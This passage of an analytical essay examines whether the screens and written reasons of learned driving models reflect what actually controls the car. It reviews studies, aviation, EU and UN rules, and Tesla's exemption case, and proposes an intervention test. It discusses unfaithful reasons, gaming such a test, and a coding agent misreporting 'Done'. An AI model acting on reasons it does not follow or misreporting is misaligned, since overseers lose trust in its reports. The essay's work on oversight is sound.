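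The language model often got facts wrong. On real scenes, it missed about a third of red lights, and 23 per cent of the red lights it did report were not there. It described the way as clear in one in five cases where the car had to stop ahead. In the difficult test, the check changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the stated reason was correct in only 40 per cent of them, according to the simulator. Extra training on the most common errors made the facts more accurate, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

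Jain and colleagues then improved the planner with two learned parts that never received the facts. One improved the choice among paths, and the other kept each plan consistent with the previous one. Together, these parts raised the score on difficult scenes from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding the free-distance clause raised it to 52.2, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and lowered the score on a test of ordinary driving from 90.2 to 88.2.

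The loss came from scenes where the original planner was already driving safely and the clause shortened its path unnecessarily. In the 344 ordinary-test scenes where that planner had made a serious error, such as a collision, the clause raised the score by 3.7 points. Shuffled facts produced about the same gain, which suggests that stopping sooner helped whether or not the stated reason was true.

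The check's fixed rule still lets people point to the fact behind a particular choice, which nobody could do with a learned part, even one that used the facts well. Jain and colleagues gave the same facts to a network that re-ranked the planner's paths. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of the difficult frames, so they clearly influenced it. Yet the path it chose agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weak design, and a better one might use the facts well.

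### Training on a planner's own record

A rule-based planner can supply true reasons because its program has to calculate them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, used three such planners in simulation. As each one produced a path, they recorded what determined it, such as the distance to a red light, the braking distance needed and the paths the planner had rejected. They turned each record into text describing the scene, the constraint, the options and the decision. They then trained a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model on 77,558 examples to write this kind of text and then produce a path, given camera images and recent motion.

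In one example, a car travelling at 4.3 metres per second is 11.6 metres from a red light and needs 12.9 metres to stop safely, so it starts to brake. The text gives the speed after every half-second, down to zero.

Gao and colleagues compared models trained on the same paths with no reasons, short reasons or detailed reasons. They measured error as the average distance from the rule-based planner's path over three seconds, and counted a path as a miss if its error exceeded a set limit.

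| Training text | Error, three cameras | Misses, three cameras | Error, eight cameras | Misses, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0.47 m | 8.3% | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| Short reasons | 0.28 m | 6.9% | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| Detailed reasons | 0.26 m | 6.4% | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

These are large improvements, but they come from simulated scenes in which the model never had to drive its own path. They also don't show that the path depends on the text. Gao and colleagues describe the two as linked "by construction", which is true of the training data because one calculation produced both. The trained model doesn't run that calculation. It generates the text and then the path, and it can still use the images to produce the path. The driving models that only weakly followed their stated reasons could do the same.

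There is some reason to expect a closer link here, because the detailed text contains nearly everything needed to work out the path. In the red-light example, the stated speed after one second is 3.8 metres per second, and the path advances 1.91 metres in the next half-second, almost exactly the distance that speed implies. A model could easily learn to follow its own written arithmetic, which is more definite than an instruction like "Slow down for the pedestrian".

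Gao and colleagues report no experiment that edits the text, but their format would make one easy. A tester could delete the red light from the text and hold the stated speed at 4.3 metres per second throughout. If the path follows the text, the car should plan to cover about 22 metres in five seconds instead of 11. If it still plans to stop after 11 metres, the path must come from something other than the text.

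Experiments with mazes suggest that training can weaken the link between what a model shows and what it does. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes models trained on correct records of a standard route-finding program, paired with correct routes. A checker could verify every step the models wrote. *Position* (2025) reports only a loose correlation between a valid record and a correct route, especially on mazes unlike those in training. Further training that rewarded correct routes improved the routes without necessarily making the records more valid. It even improved models trained on records from other mazes. A similar control for Neuro-Symbolic Drive would train one model on reasons from the wrong scenes. If that model drove just as well, the content of the reasons would not explain the gains.

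If the rule-based planner drove the car, its record would be a faithful display with no further training. Gao and colleagues give up that guarantee so that their model can plan directly from camera images, without separate software to identify objects.

### What each link costs

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with rounded items | The action depends only on the listed items | An item may be wrong or mislabelled, and anything off the list has no effect | Not measured for driving; 6.5 points on birds for separately trained stages |
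| Fact check | Every change it makes follows from a stated fact | The fact may be false or missing, and the planner's other reasons stay hidden | 2.0 points on ordinary driving for the free-distance clause |
| Training on a planner's record | The reasons in the training data are the planner's own | The trained model may ignore the reasons it writes | No loss of accuracy found, but detailed answers are about nine times as long |

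Elluswamy's objection, that readable stages discard information a driver needs, applies most strongly to the bottleneck. The loss depends on how complete the list is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test in which the list of items describing birds was cut to 22. A strict bottleneck identified only 47.6 per cent of birds correctly, while a version with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73.3 per cent. A complete list is surely harder to write for a road than for a bird.

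Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues for allowing some leakage and training the network so that correcting an item still improves its answer. This worked on the birds, and the network gave the named items much the same importance as a strict bottleneck did. That seems a good trade-off for a tool that identifies birds. In a car, though, the 500 unlabelled numbers could outweigh a pedestrian shown correctly on the screen without the driver being able to tell.

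Other designs keep both learned features and readable data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned features and which also produces structured data such as objects and road elements. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, suggests that future systems may need one compact representation for control and a separate, faithful one for people to monitor. Keeping both avoids losing information, but designers still have to make the readable part constrain the action.

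The fact check does this without taking any information away from the planner. The planner can still respond to a puddle or a chicken's legs, and the rule intervenes only when a path contradicts the sheet. For a driver, a reliable link between what is shown and what the car does for a few safety-critical facts, such as a red light or a person in the way, is probably more useful than a complete account of the plan.

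Elluswamy's objection still partly holds, because the rule can forbid a sensible path. The third clause rejects any path through an oncoming lane, so a car behind a broken-down van would wait, even on an empty road, unless waiting broke another clause. Engineers could add an exception for a clear road, but the language model would then have to report correctly that no one was coming.

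## What rules require of displays, and a test for learned systems

Carmakers do not have to use designs that tie the action to the display. Existing rules require displays to be clear, timely and accurate, but few require them to reflect the state that drives the action. Aviation rules come closest, and they apply to modes that a designer has named.

### Aircraft: the mode, not the switch

*Flight guidance system*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, covers autopilots and autothrottles on airliners. It requires each aircraft to indicate "the current mode of operation, including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows only what the pilot selected and the autopilot may have changed mode since. An earlier rule, *Flight director systems* (1977), excluded switch positions for flight directors.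 It took effect a year and a half before the light at Three Mile Island misled operators by showing the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position.

The FAA's guidance on the current rule, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), calls more directly for a faithful display: "Mode annunciation must indicate the state of the system." Manufacturers may leave out sub-modes that make no difference to the pilot, but the guidance says they should show altitude capture, because a pilot's actions may have different effects while it is active. It also calls for enough detail to make the consequences of those actions unambiguous. This is close to Degani and Heymann's test of whether a display is adequate, but the guidance gives no method for calculating the answer.

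A broader rule, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous". According to the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), this means that a qualified crew can "know what the system is doing and why". Most display rules don't go as far as requiring the "why", but the FAA adds that pilots need to know a system's use and limits, not its computer code. A manual can give that kind of explanation for a conventional autopilot, because designers wrote the autopilot's logic. A learned autopilot could print a fluent reason that had no effect on the controls, and the guidance has no test that would detect this.

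### Control rooms: two kinds of status in one sentence

The FAA also has a human factors standard for its own equipment, such as air traffic control systems. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, recommends that displayed information "accurately reflect system and environment status". Its sources for this include NUREG-0700, the guideline the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review control rooms.

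The recommendation treats faithfulness and accuracy as one property, so it doesn't help designers when the two conflict, such as when a car has missed a pedestrian. Nuclear reviewers can usually find out which property an indicator has by tracing it back to its sensor or command, but nobody can trace a learned system's display that way.

Other provisions in the chapter are more useful. Automation should show users when data are missing or invalid, or when it is relying on backup data. If the Royal Majesty's map had done this, it would have changed when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. Changing information should appear in real time, and designers must test a system in its failure modes as well as its normal ones. But the chapter sets no maximum display delay or acceptable rate of mismatches.

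Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) is a later edition that all FAA departments may use. In *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (2021), Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz drafted a new automation chapter with a section on preventing mode confusion. They left the material on operational testing for other documents.

### The EU AI Act and IEEE 7001

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires an explanation to come from the computation that produced the output, so a plausible but unfaithful one might satisfy an assessor.

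An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, and the European Commission only has to take the two Articles into account when it adds to those rules. An ordinary chatbot is generally not high-risk, so the Articles would not apply to its reasoning summaries.

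IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, addresses the question more directly by defining transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. It sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. At the middle levels for users, a system explains its latest action on request, and at a higher level it answers questions about what it would do in another situation. The definition excludes invented reasons, but the levels grade the kind of explanation offered, so an assessor would still need an experiment to find out whether the explanation was true.

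### Driver assistance: one number that limits the car

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules, applies to systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must "implement strategies to ensure mode awareness", and the car must tell the driver which mode is active, which manoeuvre is under way or planned, and when the system detects a failure or reaches one of its limits. The car's messages must also "encourage driver understanding of system's intended control outputs".

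That last requirement rightly concerns the car's next action, but a manufacturer could meet it with an arrow and a chime. The provisions on driver information do not address whether a displayed picture of the street comes from the values the system uses to steer the car.

For speed, the regulation does connect the display with the action. The car must continuously show the speed limit it has determined. Its maximum speed must come from either that limit or the driver's setting, and if the car detects a new limit below its current maximum, it must lower the maximum to match. A driver who sees the number change from 80 to 50 can therefore predict that the car will slow down. If the car has misread the sign, the number is wrong, but the display is still faithful because it shows the limit the car is using.

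### Tesla's case for European approval

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public collection of evidence for Full Self-Driving, argues that a path produced by "continuous probabilistic optimization" does not fit rules written for deterministic systems. Tesla requests five exemptions from a later version of Regulation 171:

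- On highways, the car could start manoeuvres itself and withhold requests for the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
- It could do the same on other roads.
- It could start a manoeuvre even when it has detected an inattentive driver or is giving a warning.
- It could corner harder than the regulation allows.
- It could sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

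If the fifth request were granted, the driver could no longer predict the car's speed from the limit on the screen. Tesla supports the request with 708 European driving samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. That may well be a sensible way to drive, but the screen would have to show the car's target speed as well as the limit.

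The third request affects whether drivers use the display at all. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes in North America and found that the car had prompted the driver to look at the road within the seven seconds before 0.6 per cent of them. That is about three million lane changes, though Tesla reasonably presents the rate as low. An announcement on the screen is of little use to a driver looking at a phone.

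Tesla also treats the screen as part of a driver's safety checks. In test cars in Europe, more than 90 per cent of drivers looked at a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed a lane line. Tesla's figure does not show how many looked only at the screen. Regulation 171, in its original version, does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as a relevant place to look when a car checks whether its driver is paying attention. If a glance at the screen is to replace a glance at the mirror, the screen must show the next lane accurately.

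Most of the evidence concerns outcomes. Cars using Full Self-Driving had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day, any of which could influence when drivers switch the system on. Even with those adjustments, a low collision rate would not show that the screen reflects what drives the car's actions, because a car can drive well even if its screen does not.

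Tesla's safety case depends on a driver who supervises the car and intervenes when necessary, so what the driver learns from the screen is part of that case. A regulator who considered only collisions, and not the display, would leave that part out. The main collision data also come from 2025, before Tesla released Reality View, so they can't cover the new display.

Regulation 171 is changing too, and as drivers do less, they will depend more on the information the car gives them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a plan to let cars drive at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads without asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the site, a related draft would require manufacturers to have a "system information strategy". GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when a UN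 working party adopted a further set of draft amendments, Norway's representative objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to full automation.

### A possible acceptance test

None of these rules includes an experiment that changes the control state and checks the display. The test below would add one. It combines existing rules and published experiments, and no standards body has adopted it.

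The manufacturer would first label every displayed item by where it comes from:

| Label | Meaning | On a car's screen | In a coding agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | A sensor or record shows it directly | Wheel speed | 225 tests passed, according to the log |
| Commanded | The system has ordered it | Braking requested | Changes sent to the repository |
| Inferred | The system has worked it out from other data | Pedestrian ahead | The likely cause of a bug |
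| Generated | A model has filled it in or reworded it | The far side of a parked van | A summary of the agent's reasoning |

Most labels would belong in the technical file, since a screen covered in them would be unreadable, but the operator should see one wherever a mistake is likely. "Sent, arrival not confirmed" would have been a better report than "Done" from the agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository.

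Next, the manufacturer would state the longest delay between a change in the control state and the matching change on the screen. Existing rules require "timely" messages or "real time" data, so people could disagree about whether Reality View's delay of 222 to 444 milliseconds complies. With a stated figure, a regulator could accept that delay for a parking space and reject it for a pedestrian.

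The tester would then disconnect a camera, or freeze the encoder's output, and check that the display marks the affected area as out of date. This check matters especially for a display decoder like Tesla's, which could keep drawing convincing traffic after the data had stopped arriving.

The main part of the test is a set of interventions. The tester picks a recorded scene in which a pedestrian is the only reason to brake, slightly changes the driving model's internal values, and compares the new plan and picture with the originals.

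The trial counts as a match if the planned braking and the pedestrian on the screen both disappear, and as a mismatch if only one does. If neither disappears, the trial is inconclusive, because the change may have been too weak.

The tester should find the smallest realistic change to the encoder's features that stops the braking and check whether the picture changes, then find the smallest one that removes the pedestrian from the picture and check whether the braking changes. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. Replacing all the features at once would prove as little as erasing the pedestrian from the camera image. For a system that writes reasons, the tester would edit the text and check whether the path changes in the direction the new reason implies.

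The manufacturer would repeat the whole test after every software update that could affect the driving or the display. Regulation 171 already provides for an identification number for software relevant to a car's approval, so a regulator could link each result to the version tested.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a display and a car have a true mismatch rate of *p*. The chance of seeing no mismatches in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

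(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a mismatch to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one mismatch occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials.

To be confident of passing, a manufacturer would need a display much better than required. If the true mismatch rate were one in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, the display would complete 3,000 trials without a mismatch only 37 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, the rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

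The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations that matter. If 1 per cent of the scenes show rain at night, 3,000 trials include about 30 such scenes. Thirty trials without a mismatch show only that the mismatch rate in those conditions is below about 10 per cent. Something that appears once in 10,000 scenes, such as a person carrying a mattress, would probably not appear in the trials. A regulator should therefore set a separate target for each important condition. Testing 20 conditions with 3,000 trials each would require 60,000 trials.

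Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence than their number suggests. A tester might take 30 moments from each of 100 drives and count 3,000 trials, but moments from the same drive share a street, the weather and often the same pedestrian. A common correction is:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of trials per drive and *r* is how strongly results within a drive agree, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. If every trial in a drive gives the same result, they are equivalent to only 100, and the bound is 3 per cent.

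Random trials are also a slow way to find rare faults, so testers should separately search for mismatches by any means. Feng and colleagues, for example, altered a driving model's path without altering its stated reason. Such a search cannot estimate how often mismatches occur, but one realistic failure is enough to show that the display needs work.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Manufacturers would object to the cost, particularly if they update their software every few weeks. US aviation rules offer some precedent for that objection, since they require equipment to help crews manage errors only "to the extent practicable", which the FAA takes to include economic feasibility. But the requirement that equipment behave predictably and unambiguously has no such qualification.

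The computing would probably be affordable. If each trial took 100 runs of a ten-second recording, 3,000 trials would occupy 100 in-car computers for a little over eight hours, and all 20 conditions would take about a week. Tesla has already driven more than 793,000 miles with test cars in Europe. Paying engineers to design the changes and check that they are realistic would cost more than the computing. Regulators could limit that work by starting with a few items, such as red lights and people in the car's path.

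The test also requires access to a network's internal values, which companies guard closely but would not have to publish. Under Regulation 171, approval authorities already audit manufacturers' confidential design documents, and their engineers could similarly run the test on the company's premises. The public would need only the number of trials and mismatches for each item and condition. The company would supply the testing tools and could rig them, so the engineers should confirm that the network on the test bench gives the same outputs as one taken from a production car.

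Gaming the test is harder to prevent, because a company that knew the test scenes could train its display to match the driving in those scenes and nowhere else. The authority should therefore choose the scenes and changes at random after the company has submitted its final software, and retire them after use. If a company trained its display to follow the driving model under every realistic change, the test would have achieved its purpose.

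A company could more easily game the test by showing less, since a blank screen has nothing on it to contradict the car's plan. It could also label its whole street scene "generated" and argue that nobody should expect it to match the plan. To prevent this, regulators would need to list what every display must include, such as the planned path and anything the car is braking for. They would also have to test any picture that a reasonable driver would take as a sign of what the car will do, whatever the manufacturer calls it.
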